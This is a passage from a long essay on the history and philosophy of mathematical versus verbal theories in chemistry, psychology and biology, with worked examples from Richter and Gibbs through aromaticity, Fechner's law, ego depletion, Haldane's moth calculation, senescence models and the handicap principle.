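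This makes it possible to calculate the results of experiments that nobody has done. By Richter's measurements, which differ from modern ones, neutralizing 1,000 parts by weight of hydrochloric acid takes 858 parts of magnesia or 1,107 parts of lime. He also found that 1,394 parts of sulfuric acid are equivalent to 1,000 parts of hydrochloric acid. So 1,394 parts of sulfuric acid require 858 parts of magnesia, and 1,000 parts require 858/1.394, or about 615. The same calculation for lime gives 1,107/1.394, or about 794. A chemist can establish the figure of 1,394 using magnesia alone and then predict the result for lime.

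In 1802 the physicist Ernst Gottfried Fischer collected Richter's results in a table of thirteen acids and eight bases. Its 21 numbers covered 104 combinations. Richter's own table of the following year had eighteen acids and thirty bases, so 48 numbers covered 540 combinations.

Richter also believed that the weights had to form a mathematical series. To neutralize 1,000 parts of hydrochloric acid, he needed 734 parts of alumina, 858 of magnesia, 1,107 of lime or 3,099 of baryta. The gaps between these numbers are 124, 249 and 1,992. The second gap is almost twice the first, and the third is exactly eight times the second. Richter changed 124 to 124.5, so that each weight after the first was 734 plus 1, 3 or 19 times 124.5, to within half a part. He concluded that the multipliers followed the odd numbers and that the missing odd numbers belonged to undiscovered bases. When he tried to fit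 a series for sulfuric acid, he had to subtract 3 from one term and 13 from another. In 1802 he departed from the odd numbers by assigning beryllium six times 124.5.

No such series exists. Fischer kept Richter's proportions but rejected his series, and other chemists also praised the experiments and criticized the speculation. Richter derived the proportions and the series partly from the same data, but he based the proportions on a regularity he had seen in the laboratory and adjusted his data to fit the series.

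Schummer's claim that Richter refuted Kant is too strong. Richter showed that calculation has a place in chemistry, but he did not find the a priori law of motion that Kant had asked for. Nobody could have worked out the figure of 858 without weighing magnesia. Kant may have become more hopeful about chemistry for other reasons. He gave up the phlogiston theory in favor of Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his late notes suggest that he thought he could supply the missing foundation.

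### From Comte to Dirac

Auguste Comte, the French founder of positivism, went further than Kant. Between 1830 and 1842 he wrote that attempts to treat chemical questions mathematically were "profoundly irrational, and antipathetic to the nature of these phenomena". Gavroglu and Simões (2012) quote this remark in *From Physical Chemistry to Quantum Chemistry* and note that early nineteenth-century chemistry was as successful as physics without depending much on mathematics. Comte was therefore roughly right about the chemistry of his day, apart from the arithmetic of combining weights, but he was wrong to think this could never change.

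Much of chemistry's later progress came from diagrams. In 1865 August Kekulé proposed that benzene is a ring of six carbon atoms joined by alternating single and double bonds. His theory had no equations, but it led to a definite prediction that chemists showed to be false. If a chemist replaces the hydrogen atoms on two neighboring carbons, the diagram implies that two different compounds can result, depending on whether a single or a double bond lies between those carbons. Chemists found only one (Escayola, Solà and Poater, 2026, *Exploring the Boundaries of Aromaticity in Complex Structures and Excited States*). Kekulé responded by proposing that the molecule switches between two arrangements.

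The first general mathematical theory in chemistry came from thermodynamics. In the 1870s the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs worked out the conditions for chemical equilibrium. One of his results, the phase rule, takes only a little algebra. A phase is a uniform part of a mixture, such as ice, liquid water or vapor. If C substances are spread over P phases, describing the mixture takes a temperature, a pressure, and C − 1 proportions for each phase, which makes P(C − 1) + 2 numbers. At equilibrium no substance has any tendency to move from one phase to another, which adds C(P − 1) equations. Subtracting the equations from the numbers leaves

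F = C − P + 2

where F is how many of the numbers one can choose freely. For pure water, C is 1. When liquid and vapor are both present, F is 1, so choosing the pressure fixes the boiling point. With ice present as well, F is 0, and all three can exist together at only one temperature and pressure.

The phase rule is fully mathematical but requires no assumptions about atoms or how they move. Kant had not considered that chemistry might become mathematical in this way.

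Many chemists disliked the change. In 1907 the British chemist Arthur Smithells complained that mathematics had brutally invaded their field. Gavroglu and Simões describe how Gilbert Lewis tried to make thermodynamics usable in the laboratory. Existing equations mostly treated vapors as perfect gases, which real vapors are not. Lewis introduced a quantity he called activity, which measures a substance's tendency to take part in a reaction, and showed chemists how to determine ratios of activities by experiment. He failed to persuade chemists to rebuild thermodynamics around his ideas, but by 1920 physical chemists everywhere were calculating with activities.

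In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the physical laws underlying the whole of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. Quantum mechanics came closer than anything before it to the law Kant had wanted, since it describes mathematically how the parts of matter behave. But physicists had learned it from experiments, so it still lacked the kind of certainty he required.

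The one difficulty Dirac acknowledged was large. A benzene molecule has 42 electrons, each with three coordinates, so the function that describes them depends on 126 variables even if the nuclei stay still. Recording that function at just ten values of each variable would take 10¹²⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists had to approximate the function, and they used their older concepts to decide how.

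In 1933 Linus Pauling and George Wheland treated benzene as a mixture of five conventional diagrams, two of them Kekulé's. They called the relation between the diagrams resonance and calculated how much each group of diagrams contributed to the molecule's extra stability. They chose the strength of the main interaction to match measurements of heat, rather than deriving it from quantum mechanics. Pauling admitted that the choice of diagrams was somewhat arbitrary, but thought resonance was useful enough to make up for it.

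Wheland came to think that resonance was a "man-made" concept, not something a molecule does. He compared benzene to a rhinoceros described to medieval people as a cross between a dragon and a unicorn. The description may help them picture the rhinoceros, which is real, but there are no dragons or unicorns. Pauling objected, although both men accepted the same quantum mechanics. That theory evidently did not settle whether one of chemistry's most useful explanations described anything real.

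### Bonds, arrows and aromatic rings

Chemists still rely on concepts that nobody has defined exactly. Merino, Solà and colleagues (2023) asked a panel of specialists about one of them, aromaticity. Panelist Gernot Frenking calls such concepts, including the chemical bond, "unicorns in the world of chemistry", because everyone seems to know them though no one has ever seen one. The equations of quantum mechanics have terms for nuclei and electrons but none for the bond.

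Organic chemists explain reactions by drawing curved arrows that show where pairs of electrons go. William Kermack, who later helped create the epidemic model, published early examples with Robert Robinson in 1922. To show how hydroxide turns bromomethane into methanol, a chemist draws one arrow from the oxygen to the carbon, for the new bond, and another from the carbon–bromine bond to the bromine. The second arrow is necessary because carbon can form only four bonds. Such rules exclude many impossible reactions, but they do not determine how fast a reaction goes or which of two permitted reactions will predominate. Chemists work those out from measurements, calculations or experience with similar molecules.

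Aromaticity is the special stability of certain rings, such as benzene, whose electrons spread around the whole ring. Under Hückel's rule, which comes from an approximate quantum calculation, a flat ring of this kind is aromatic if it has 4n + 2 shared electrons, where n is a whole number. Benzene qualifies because it has six, while cyclooctatetraene has eight and behaves like an ordinary chain with double bonds. Merino and colleagues cite an estimate that about two-thirds of known compounds are aromatic or contain aromatic rings, but their panel could not agree on what aromaticity is.

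This is not for lack of numbers. *Why Aromaticity Is a Suspicious Concept?* gives a list of thirty indices and describes it as incomplete. One of the simplest, called HOMA, uses the lengths of the bonds in a ring. For rings of carbon,

HOMA = 1 − 257.7 × the average of (1.388 − R)²

where R is the length of each bond in ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter). Benzene's bonds are about 1.397 ångströms long, so it scores 0.98. Chemists chose the constant 257.7 so that a benzene with fixed single and double bonds would score zero. As *The Form of the HOMA Geometric Aromaticity Index Is Universal* points out, that molecule does not exist.

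Other indices use energy, the sharing of electrons among atoms, or the current that a magnetic field produces around the ring, and their results can differ widely. Coronene and isocoronene contain the same atoms in different arrangements. *Aromaticity* reports that coronene is more stable by 105 kilocalories per mole, which makes it more aromatic by the energy criterion, while a magnetic measure ranks isocoronene higher. For comparison, aromaticity stabilizes benzene by about 30 kilocalories per mole. Strain also affects stability, so it may account for some of the gap between coronene and isocoronene. One of Merino's panelists estimated that strain in benzene's compressed bonds raises the molecule's energy by about as much as aromaticity lowers it.

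Escayola and colleagues give a starker example, a ring of boron and nitrogen atoms in an excited state. Its magnetic ring current is about 60 percent of that in a comparable aromatic ring of carbon. But an index of electron sharing is about 17 times smaller than in the carbon ring, and the ring gains almost no stability. A chemist could call it aromatic or not, depending on which index they used.

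Specialists disagree about whether to try to make the concept of aromaticity clearer. Miquel Solà, one of the panelists, wants chemistry's international standards body to update its 1999 definition. Frenking thinks that every attempt to clarify the concept has made it more confusing. *Molecular Aromaticity from a Magnetic Perspective* similarly argues that the many computational methods have not clarified the definition. Ottosson (2023) considers the concept "possibly fuzzier than ever", but notes that the field has grown fivefold in two decades.

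In Carnap's terms, chemists have many exact explications of aromaticity but do not agree on which is similar enough to the informal concept. When they disagree about a molecule's aromaticity, they run computations and then argue about which ones matter. Aromaticity is thus a good example of a concept that has remained informal despite extensive quantification. It is not a clear example of a final informal theory, because much of what chemists understand about it comes from quantum mechanics.

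Kant's forecast for chemistry as a whole was much better than Comte's. He expected great difficulty, and Dirac's claim came 143 years later and depended on a kind of physics Kant could not have imagined. But Kant's critics are right that chemists had shared methods, accumulating results and reliable predictions well before 1929, which matters more for the question of maturity. In 1871, for example, Dmitri Mendeleev used his periodic table to predict the properties of gallium, four years before anyone found it. A science can evidently mature without a mathematical theory of its most basic processes, but chemistry doesn't show that a science can mature without any mathematics, because every chemical formula depends on the sort of proportions Richter measured.

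### Equations for the mind

Kant's own philosophy suggests a reply to his complaint that mental states have only one dimension, time. In *Quantifying Inner Experience?*, Kraus points to Kant's principle that whatever we sense has a degree. A pain can be more or less intense at a single instant, although we can't divide it into smaller pains as we divide a line into shorter lines. Kraus argues that measurement requires not only degrees but also magnitudes that add up and some standard outside the mind.

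Johann Friedrich Herbart, who held Kant's old chair at Königsberg, made a similar reply in the 1820s. He pointed out that ideas vary in strength as well as in time, which gave him two variables to work with. Herbart assumed that opposed ideas suppress one another. For three completely opposed ideas of strengths a, b and c, from strongest to weakest, he took the total suppression to be b + c and divided it among them so that weaker ideas lost more, in inverse proportion to their strength. The weakest idea then drops out of consciousness if

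c ≤ b√(a/(a + b))

If the two stronger ideas each have a strength of 10, the third needs a strength above 7.07 to stay in mind. With only two ideas, neither can ever push the other out completely. Both results follow from Herbart's assumptions, though few people would guess them. But Herbart had no way to measure the strength of an idea and did not think psychologists could do experiments, so nobody could test whether the threshold was 7.07.

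Gustav Fechner had a measurable quantity to work with, the smallest difference people can notice between two stimuli. In the 1830s Ernst Heinrich Weber had found that for weights this difference is roughly a fixed proportion of the weight. If the proportion is 2 percent, someone holding 100 grams can notice an extra 2 grams, but someone holding 1,000 grams needs an extra 20 grams to notice a difference. Weber's law is ΔI/I = k, where I is the intensity of the stimulus, ΔI is the smallest noticeable increase, and k is constant.

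In 1860 Fechner added the assumption that every just noticeable difference is an equal step in sensation. If S is the strength of the sensation, a small change in it is then

dS = c × dI/I

where c is a constant. Adding up these changes from the faintest noticeable stimulus, I₀, gives Fechner's law:

S = c × ln(I/I₀)

Every doubling of the stimulus therefore adds the same amount of sensation. If the smallest noticeable increase is 2 percent, going from 100 to 200 grams takes about 35 noticeable steps, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000.

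A century later, the American psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to assign numbers to how bright a light seemed or how strong a shock felt. Their answers fit a different law, S = aIⁿ, in which the exponent n depends on the sense. It is about 0.33 for the brightness of a light and about 3.5 for electric shock. Doubling the light's intensity makes it seem only about 1.26 times as bright, while doubling the current makes a shock feel about 11 times as strong.

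Weber's law cannot show whether Fechner's law or Stevens's law is right. It leads to Fechner's law if each just noticeable difference adds a constant amount to the sensation, and to Stevens's if each adds a constant percentage. Stevens had direct evidence only if the numbers people gave to their sensations are proportional to what they feel, which is also an assumption. The dispute is about what it means to measure a sensation, so more precise experiments on noticeable differences would not resolve it.

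Kant was too pessimistic about the psychology of sensation. Fechner and Stevens found mathematical regularities in how people report sensations by comparing those reports with physical stimuli. But sensation is a small part of psychology, and much of the rest, including most work on personality, motivation and social behavior, still relies on verbal theories.

### The theory crisis

In the 2010s psychologists discovered that many published findings did not hold up when others repeated the experiments. They first blamed poor methods, and many journals began to accept study plans before researchers collected any data. *Poor hypotheses and research waste in biology* (Nakagawa, Armitage and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which studies accepted this way supported their hypotheses about 40 percent of the time, against more than 85 percent for traditional studies. Better methods exposed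 wrong predictions but did not explain why psychologists had made so many.

Since about 2019, a number of psychologists have blamed their field's problems on a "theory crisis". In *Addressing the Theory Crisis in Psychology* (2019), Klaus Oberauer and Stephan Lewandowsky argued that verbal theories seldom strictly imply the hypotheses that researchers test. A failed prediction then does little damage, because supporters can say the theory never implied it. Oberauer and Lewandowsky recommended formal models as a remedy. Paul Meehl had made a similar complaint in 1978, writing that psychological theories tend to fade away without anyone refuting them.

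The theory of ego depletion holds that self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who have just resisted one temptation do worse at resisting the next. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested the theory on more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. Roy Baumeister, who had proposed the theory, and Kathleen Vohs objected that the study's first task, spotting the letter "e" in words, had not made people overcome a habit and so had not used up their self-control. The theory was stated only in words, and nothing in it ruled out this objection.

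A formal version would commit its supporters to specific predictions. Suppose the first task reduces self-control by an amount D, and people recover at a steady proportional rate, so that after t minutes the remaining deficit is D × e^(−t/r), where r is the recovery time. If r is five minutes, about 14 percent of the deficit should remain after ten minutes, and a large effect after an hour would show that this version is wrong.

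In *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* (2021), Markus Eronen and Laura Bringmann argued that psychology has too few robust phenomena to constrain its theories, and that psychologists often don't know whether their tests measure what they are supposed to. They concluded that researchers should first establish the phenomena and clarify the concepts. The equation for ego depletion also illustrates their point, because it doesn't show whether spotting letters requires self-control. If spotting letters doesn't require self-control, D is zero for that task, and the 2016 result is no evidence against the model.

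Formal theories can also fail to reach the people who test them. Nakagawa and colleagues report a 2022 survey of theorists in ecology and evolution, fields with many mathematical models. The theorists said that other researchers cited their models correctly and specifically 45 percent of the time, vaguely 36 percent of the time, and wrongly 19 percent of the time, though theorists may judge others' use of their work harshly. A deeper problem is that a model's predictions can reverse when its parameters change. Researchers in the field often can't measure those parameters, so they have to use judgment, as they would with a verbal theory.

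Both sides have a point and their advice is mostly compatible, but psychology's history slightly favors starting with phenomena. Herbart had equations but no measurements, and little came of the equations. Clark Hull's mathematical theory of learning did not bring lasting agreement. Fechner, by contrast, began with a regularity that other people could check. But he also exposed his assumption that all just noticeable differences feel equally large by writing down a derivation, and Stevens could then challenge it.

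## Verbal and mathematical theories in biology

Some verbal theories in biology have lasted for more than a century, while others turned out to be wrong or incomplete when someone put them into equations. Both kinds come from the same science, and sometimes from the same scientist, so comparing them is a fairly direct way to learn what mathematics adds.

In *Theory, models and biology*, Shou, Bergstrom and colleagues (2015) point out that Darwin never expressed natural selection mathematically and regretted knowing so little mathematics. They accept that a theory can be useful without equations, but they call the development of a mathematical model "a hallmark of a maturing theory". Several biologists and philosophers have given reasons to doubt this.

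### Why biology might be different

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr argued for decades that biology is an autonomous science, and that people should not judge it by the standards of physics. One of his reasons was that living things are individuals. Unlike electrons, which are all identical, the animals in a sexually reproducing population all differ, and natural selection depends on those differences. Mayr also thought that biologists need historical explanations, which physicists seldom do. In 1961 he asked why the warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had flown south on the night of August 25. The physiological part of the answer is that the days had grown short enough to make the bird ready to migrate, and cold air arrived that night. The historical part is that warblers eat insects, so birds that stayed north for the winter starved and left no descendants.

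Mayr was right that biologists ask some questions that physicists don't, but those questions may still have mathematical answers. Statisticians have good tools for describing populations whose members differ. The individuality of organisms is a better objection to particular models, such as an epidemic model that treats everybody as interchangeable, than to mathematical theories in general.

The philosopher John Beatty argued in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* (1995) that any general truth about living things is either a truth of mathematics, physics or chemistry, or a product of evolution. He concluded that truths produced by evolution are not laws of nature, because evolution could have produced something different. For example, Mendel's rule says that a parent passes on each of its two copies of a gene half the time. This holds because of the way cells divide to make eggs and sperm,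 and that process evolved. The rule also has exceptions. Some male mice carry a stretch of chromosome that disables sperm lacking it, and they often pass it to more than 90 percent of their offspring.

If Beatty is right, biology can never be a proper science in Kant's sense, because its distinctive generalizations could have been otherwise. But it can still be mathematical, because a rule like Mendel's works just as well in calculations even though it is an accident of history. Genetic counselors use it to tell two carriers of a recessive disease that each of their children has a one in four chance of having the disease.

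In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described what biologists look for, if not laws. They defined a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they produce regular changes from start to finish. When a nerve cell signals to its neighbor, for example, an electrical pulse reaches the end of the cell and opens channels in its membrane. Calcium flows in and makes small sacs of a chemical transmitter merge with the membrane. The transmitter spills out, crosses the gap between the cells, and attaches to receptors on the other side. This description explains why the signal passes and how to stop it, for instance by blocking the calcium. It comes close to the explanation from grounds that Kant wanted, without using mathematics.

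A verbal description like this leaves out amounts and speeds. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse, based on currents they had measured in the giant nerve fibers of squid. The equations gave a speed of 18.8 meters per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. Nobody could have calculated that figure from a verbal account. But Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the good fit was no evidence for the mechanism they had in mind. Biologists worked out how the channels open and close only later, largely by other methods.

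### Cell theory and the central dogma

Cell theory holds that all organisms consist of cells and that every cell comes from an earlier cell. Matthias Schleiden and Theodor Schwann argued in 1838 and 1839 that plants and animals consist of cells, but they wrongly thought that new cells formed out of a fluid, rather like crystals. In the 1850s Robert Remak and Rudolf Virchow replaced this with the view that cells arise only by division. Remak showed that Schwann was mistaken by watching cells divide in embryos, without using equations.

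Cell theory implies that a tumor must descend from some earlier cell, so pathologists try to find out which kind of cell it began as. Biologists have written many mathematical models of how cells grow, divide and move, and a few, such as Nicolas Rashevsky, hoped for a mathematical biology as general as physics. These models do not replace cell theory, because they assume that there are cells. When specialists disagree about an awkward case, such as a slime mold with thousands of nuclei inside a single membrane, they look at how it develops and argue about what to call it. Cell theory is therefore informal by the test of what specialists do when they disagree, and after about 170 years it is one of the best candidates for a final informal theory.

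Cell theory is too simple to be worth formalizing. Anyone can write "every cell comes from a cell" in logical notation, but nobody would learn anything from it. People can draw the theory's main consequences without formal notation, which may be why it has lasted in words.

Francis Crick's central dogma of molecular biology, which he published in 1958, holds that once information has passed into a protein, it cannot get out again. Crick used "information" to mean the exact order of the bases in DNA or RNA, or of the amino acids in a protein. Cells copy DNA into RNA and use the RNA to build proteins, but they cannot read a protein to make the matching RNA or DNA.

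Many people learned a cruder version of Crick's central dogma, that DNA makes RNA and RNA makes protein. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore independently discovered an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and an article in *Nature* announced that the dogma had been reversed. Crick replied by listing the nine possible transfers of information among the three kinds of molecule, including transfers from a molecule to another of its own kind. He thought three of these occur in all cells and three more might occur in special circumstances. The dogma forbade only the three that start from protein. Copying RNA into DNA was one of the special cases, so the enzyme refuted the crude version but not Crick's. Suppes wanted formalization to prevent this sort of confusion, and Crick cleared it up with a definition and a diagram of arrows.

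At about the same time, Crick worked on a mathematical theory that did much worse. Cells read the bases of RNA in groups of three. With four kinds of base there are 64 possible triplets, but proteins use only 20 amino acids, and it was unclear how a cell could tell where each triplet begins. In 1957 Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel proposed that only some triplets code for an amino acid, and that these never appear when the sequence is read out of step. This excludes AAA, because it appears out of step in AAAAAA, and the three other triplets that repeat a single base, which leaves 60. If AAC codes for an amino acid, ACA and CAA can't, because both appear out of step in AACAAC. The 60 triplets fall into 20 such groups of three, and at most one triplet in each group can code for an amino acid. There can therefore be at most 20 coding triplets, exactly the number of amino acids.

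The comma-free code was a beautiful theory, but it was wrong. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei gave a cell extract some RNA that contained only the base U, and the extract made a protein that contained only the amino acid phenylalanine. This meant that UUU codes for an amino acid, which the theory had ruled out. To its credit, the theory was exact enough for one experiment to refute it. But its exactness had also made its match with the number of amino acids, 20, look like strong evidence when it was a coincidence. Crick's verbal theory had no such coincidence in its favor, and it has outlasted the code by more than sixty years.

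### Haldane's defense of mathematical genetics

Mathematics has a much better record in the study of evolution. In the 1920s and 1930s Ronald Fisher, Sewall Wright and J. B. S. Haldane worked out how natural selection changes the frequencies of genes. But in 1959 Mayr complained that the early geneticists had treated evolution as adding beans to a bag and taking others out, as though the value of a gene did not depend on the genes around it. He asked what exactly the mathematical school had contributed.

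Haldane replied in *A Defense of Beanbag Genetics* (1964). He compared mathematics to scaffolding within which biologists can build a reasonably secure theory that they can state in words. Without this scaffolding, he thought, verbal arguments about evolution were unsafe, partly because they seldom show whether an effect is large enough to matter.

Haldane, for example, calculated in 1924 how strongly selection had favored the dark form of the peppered moth. This form was rare around Manchester in 1848 and had almost entirely replaced the light form by 1901. Suppose it went from 1 percent of the moths to 99 percent in 50 generations. The ratio of dark to light moths then rose from 1/99 to 99, a factor of about 9,800. If each form bred true, dark moths would have needed about 20 percent more surviving offspring in every generation, since 1.2 multiplied by itself 50 times is roughly 9,100.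 But the gene for darkness is dominant, so many copies of the gene for lightness are carried by dark moths, where selection does not act on them. Allowing for this, Haldane found that dark moths must have left about 50 percent more offspring than light ones.

Most biologists at the time thought selection was far weaker than that. In 1953 Bernard Kettlewell released marked moths in a polluted wood near Birmingham and recaptured about 28 percent of the dark ones but only 13 percent of the light ones. Biologists could have inferred from a verbal theory that dark moths had an advantage, but not that it had to be so large.

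Mathematics can also separate verbal theories that seem to predict the same thing. When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, a few bacteria often survive, and their descendants are resistant. Perhaps contact with the virus makes a few bacteria resistant, or some were already resistant because of random mutations. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück realized that these explanations predict different amounts of variation between similar cultures. If contact causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of acquiring it, and the variance in the number of survivors should be about equal to the mean. If resistance comes from random mutations, an early one leaves many resistant descendants, so a few cultures should have very many survivors. In one experiment, 11 of 20 cultures had no resistant bacteria and one had 107. The mean was about 11 and the variance about 700. Shou and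 colleagues rightly call this a crucial contribution from theory.

Mayr's complaint is still partly justified. Haldane's figure of 50 percent is an average over moths with different genes in different woods, and it does not explain why dark moths did better. Kettlewell had to watch birds eating moths to find that out.

### Whether biology is beyond computation

Mayr thought biologists could do without much mathematics. Garte, Marshall and Kauffman (2025), in *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics in the Biological Sciences*, go further and claim that there can be no complete mathematical theory of living things. They also make a more modest and much better supported claim, that exact laws are rare in biology.

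Biological categories tend to have blurred edges. No one can say how many bases in a gene must change before it becomes a different gene, and every definition of a species has exceptions. Garte and colleagues suggest that biologists should rely more on inequalities than on equations. For example, a population of cells survives only if its growth rate is above one, whatever the exact rate is. This is sensible advice, but less of a break with mathematics than it sounds. The condition for an epidemic to grow is also an inequality, and Kermack and McKendrick derived it from equations that hold only approximately.

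Garte and colleagues also argue that any mathematical account of natural selection is circular, because biologists can measure fitness only by counting survivors and offspring. It would be circular to say that dark moths left more offspring because they were fitter. But Haldane inferred the size of their advantage from how fast they had spread, and Kettlewell checked it by a different method, which could have shown no advantage.

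The stronger claim is that mathematical proofs show that biology exceeds computation. One argument starts from the fact that nobody can list every use of an object such as an engine block. Under an axiom of set theory, two sets are identical if they have the same members. Garte and colleagues conclude that set theory doesn't apply to uses, since they can't be listed, and that evolution, in which old parts keep gaining new uses, therefore has no mathematical theory. But the axiom doesn't require anybody to list a set's members, and mathematicians constantly work with sets that nobody can list, such as the real numbers.

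Another argument relies on theorems by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Gödel proved that if a program can list the axioms of a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic, the system leaves some statements about numbers undecided. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Garte and colleagues infer that every scientific description that uses mathematics is incomplete. If that followed, it would count equally against physics, where they think mathematics works very well. Turing's result even counts against their argument, because it shows that nobody has a general method for predicting what machines that follow fixed rules at every step will eventually do. Evolution could therefore be just as unpredictable and still be a computation.

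The remaining claim is that organisms make genuine choices, which no program could make. When researchers keep flatworms in a barium solution, the worms' heads degenerate, and they grow new heads that tolerate barium, although flatworms do not encounter it in the wild. Only a few genes change their activity. This is remarkable, but not knowing how the worms do it does not show that no computation could. Garte and colleagues concede that they cannot prove that organisms really choose, or that the universe is not deterministic. Their conclusion depends on those choices, so it is a conjecture rather than a theorem.

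### Background mortality and aging

In 1957 the evolutionary biologist George C. Williams predicted that "low adult death rates should be associated with low rates of senescence", and high ones with high rates (quoted in Dańko, Burger and colleagues, 2018, *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence*). Senescence is the decline in survival and fertility as an organism ages. Biologists usually apply the prediction to extrinsic mortality, meaning deaths from causes such as predators and bad weather that kill at every age alike. The reasoning is intuitive. If a predator will probably eat a mouse before it is two, natural selection should only weakly favor a gene that would keep it healthy at three. Birds and bats also seem to fit the prediction, since they can fly away from predators and tend to outlive ground mammals of the same size.

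A small example shows what the argument leaves out. Suppose that the animals of some species have two offspring at age one and two more at age two, and that half of them survive each year. A newborn has a 1/2 chance of reaching age one and a 1/4 chance of reaching age two, so on average it will have 1 offspring at age one and 0.5 at age two. In a growing population, late offspring count for less, because each is a smaller share of a larger total. If the population multiplies by λ every year, one has to divide the births at age one by λ and those at age two by λ². The growth rate is the value of λ at which the results add up to one:

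1/λ + 0.5/λ² = 1

The solution is λ = 1.366, which makes the two terms 0.73 and 0.27. These are the weights that selection gives to the two ages. A gene that increases births at age one by 10 percent adds 7.3 percent to the total, while the same increase at age two adds 2.7 percent.

Now suppose a new predator halves yearly survival, from a half to a quarter. Average births fall to 0.5 at age one and 0.125 at age two:

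0.5/λ + 0.125/λ² = 1

Growth falls by exactly half, to 0.683, but the two terms are still 0.73 and 0.27. An animal that reaches age one is now half as likely to reach age two. But the population is shrinking, so an offspring born a year later makes up a larger share of it and counts for twice as much as before. These changes cancel, so the strength of selection against aging is unchanged.

The same thing happens in an example from *Extrinsic mortality and senescence* (de Vries, Galipaud and Kokko, 2023), which compares a mouse that has a 20 percent chance of surviving each year with a bat that has a 60 percent chance. Being able to breed a second time increases the mouse's average number of offspring by 20 percent and the bat's by 60 percent, which seems to confirm what Williams said. But it increases the growth rate of both populations by 17 percent, and the growth rate is what matters in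 a growing population.

But no population can grow forever, and the result depends on how crowding stops the growth. Suppose animals would have four offspring a year if they had enough room, and compare a population in which half survive each year with one in which a quarter do. If crowding reduces births until numbers are steady, λ is 1 and late offspring count as much as early ones. The weights then depend only on how many animals reach each age. Age two gets a third of the weight when half survive, but only a fifth when a quarter survive. In this case, selection against aging is weaker where mortality is higher, as Williams predicted.

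If crowding instead kills animals of all ages alike, yearly survival in both populations settles at about 21 percent, the rate at which four births a year keep numbers steady. The weights are then the same, so the effect disappears.

If crowding kills only the older animals, the effect can even reverse. In a steady population, each animal leaves one offspring on average, so births at age two must make up for any shortfall at age one. Suppose animals have 1.5 offspring a year. If 60 percent reach age one, a newborn will on average have 0.9 offspring at that age, and the other 0.1 must come at age two. If only 50 percent reach age one, the figures are 0.75 and 0.25. Higher background mortality has raised the weight on age two from 10 to 25 percent, so it favors slower aging.

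De Vries and colleagues found the same three patterns when they simulated ten forms of crowding, including sudden die-offs and competition for territories. Field evidence is also mixed. As predicted, opossums on an island with few predators age more slowly than those on the mainland, but guppies that live with more predators age more slowly too, contrary to the prediction. Few of these studies measured how crowding affects animals of different ages, so they can't show which version of the model applies. De Vries and colleagues point out that patterns like the one Williams predicted are common across species, which may indicate that crowding usually harms the young.

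In *Evolutionary ecology of senescence and a reassessment of Williams' 'extrinsic mortality' hypothesis*, Moorad, Promislow and Silvertown (2019) say that formal theory shows Williams' hypothesis is wrong and that it prospered because it was intuitive. That is a little harsh, because his prediction holds under at least one plausible kind of crowding. But his verbal argument did not show that crowding mattered. Nakagawa and colleagues think the argument often misdirected research, because biologists may have tested it in species to which it did not apply.

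The equations did not end the dispute, either. An experimenter might keep removing flies from a cage and find that the remaining flies, with more room, survive so much better that total mortality does not change. If they age no differently afterward, one can conclude either that extrinsic mortality has no effect on aging or that the experiment failed to increase mortality. De Vries and colleagues see merit in both views. The disagreement is about what "higher extrinsic mortality" means, so more algebra won't settle it.

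### The handicap principle

A peacock's tail seems to make its life harder, and in 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that this handicap is the tail's function. Females want high-quality mates, so low-quality males have a reason to fake quality. Zahavi argued that a male who has survived with a large tail has passed a test that a weak male would have failed. He later claimed that all honest signals work this way, and that they are honest because they are wasteful. He called this the handicap principle.

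Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, recount how badly other biologists received the idea. Richard Dawkins remarked that, by this logic, selection should favor males with only one leg and one eye. John Maynard Smith objected that a choosy female's offspring would inherit the handicap along with the quality, and that no one could tell from a verbal argument which would matter more. In three mathematical models published between 1976 and 1978, the idea did not work.

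In 1977 Zahavi suggested instead that males might adjust their signals to their own condition, because the same signal burdens a weak male more than a strong one. Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, built a model on this assumption, in which males choose how much to advertise and females choose how to respond. At equilibrium, where no individual can gain by acting differently, better males advertise more, so females can trust the signal. Grafen concluded that Zahavi's major claims were "thus vindicated". Maynard Smith publicly apologized to Zahavi. Dawkins wrote that "now we all have to change our minds", in a passage quoted in *Math convinces Dawkins* (Khan 2008).

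Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's model supports Zahavi's suggestion of 1977 but not the handicap principle. A simple example shows the difference. Suppose a long tail attracts enough mates to give a male four extra offspring, but growing it makes a strong male lose one offspring and a weak male lose five. Strong males gain three overall and weak males would lose one, so only strong males grow long tails and the signal is honest. If strong males lost nothing by growing the tail, weak males would still be worse off with one, so the signal would still be honest. But if growing the tail made every male lose three offspring, all of them would gain one overall by growing it, and females couldn't use tail length to tell strong males from weak ones. The signal is honest because cheats would lose more than they gain, and honest males need not lose anything.

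Grafen drew conclusions about total costs, but according to Penn and Számadó his equations imply only that an increase in advertising must cost worse males more than better ones. Honest signals were costly in his model because he separately assumed that the worst males' signals cost nothing. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, dropped restrictions of this kind and found infinitely many equilibria with honest signals. In some, the signals cost nothing, and in others they benefit the signaler even apart from the receiver's response.

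Grafen's models also did not answer Maynard Smith's original objection, because they assumed that a male's quality depended on his environment and not on his genes. When the economists Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson built a model in which females benefit from how well their mates survive, they found an honest equilibrium only if females did not bear the cost of the males' advertising.

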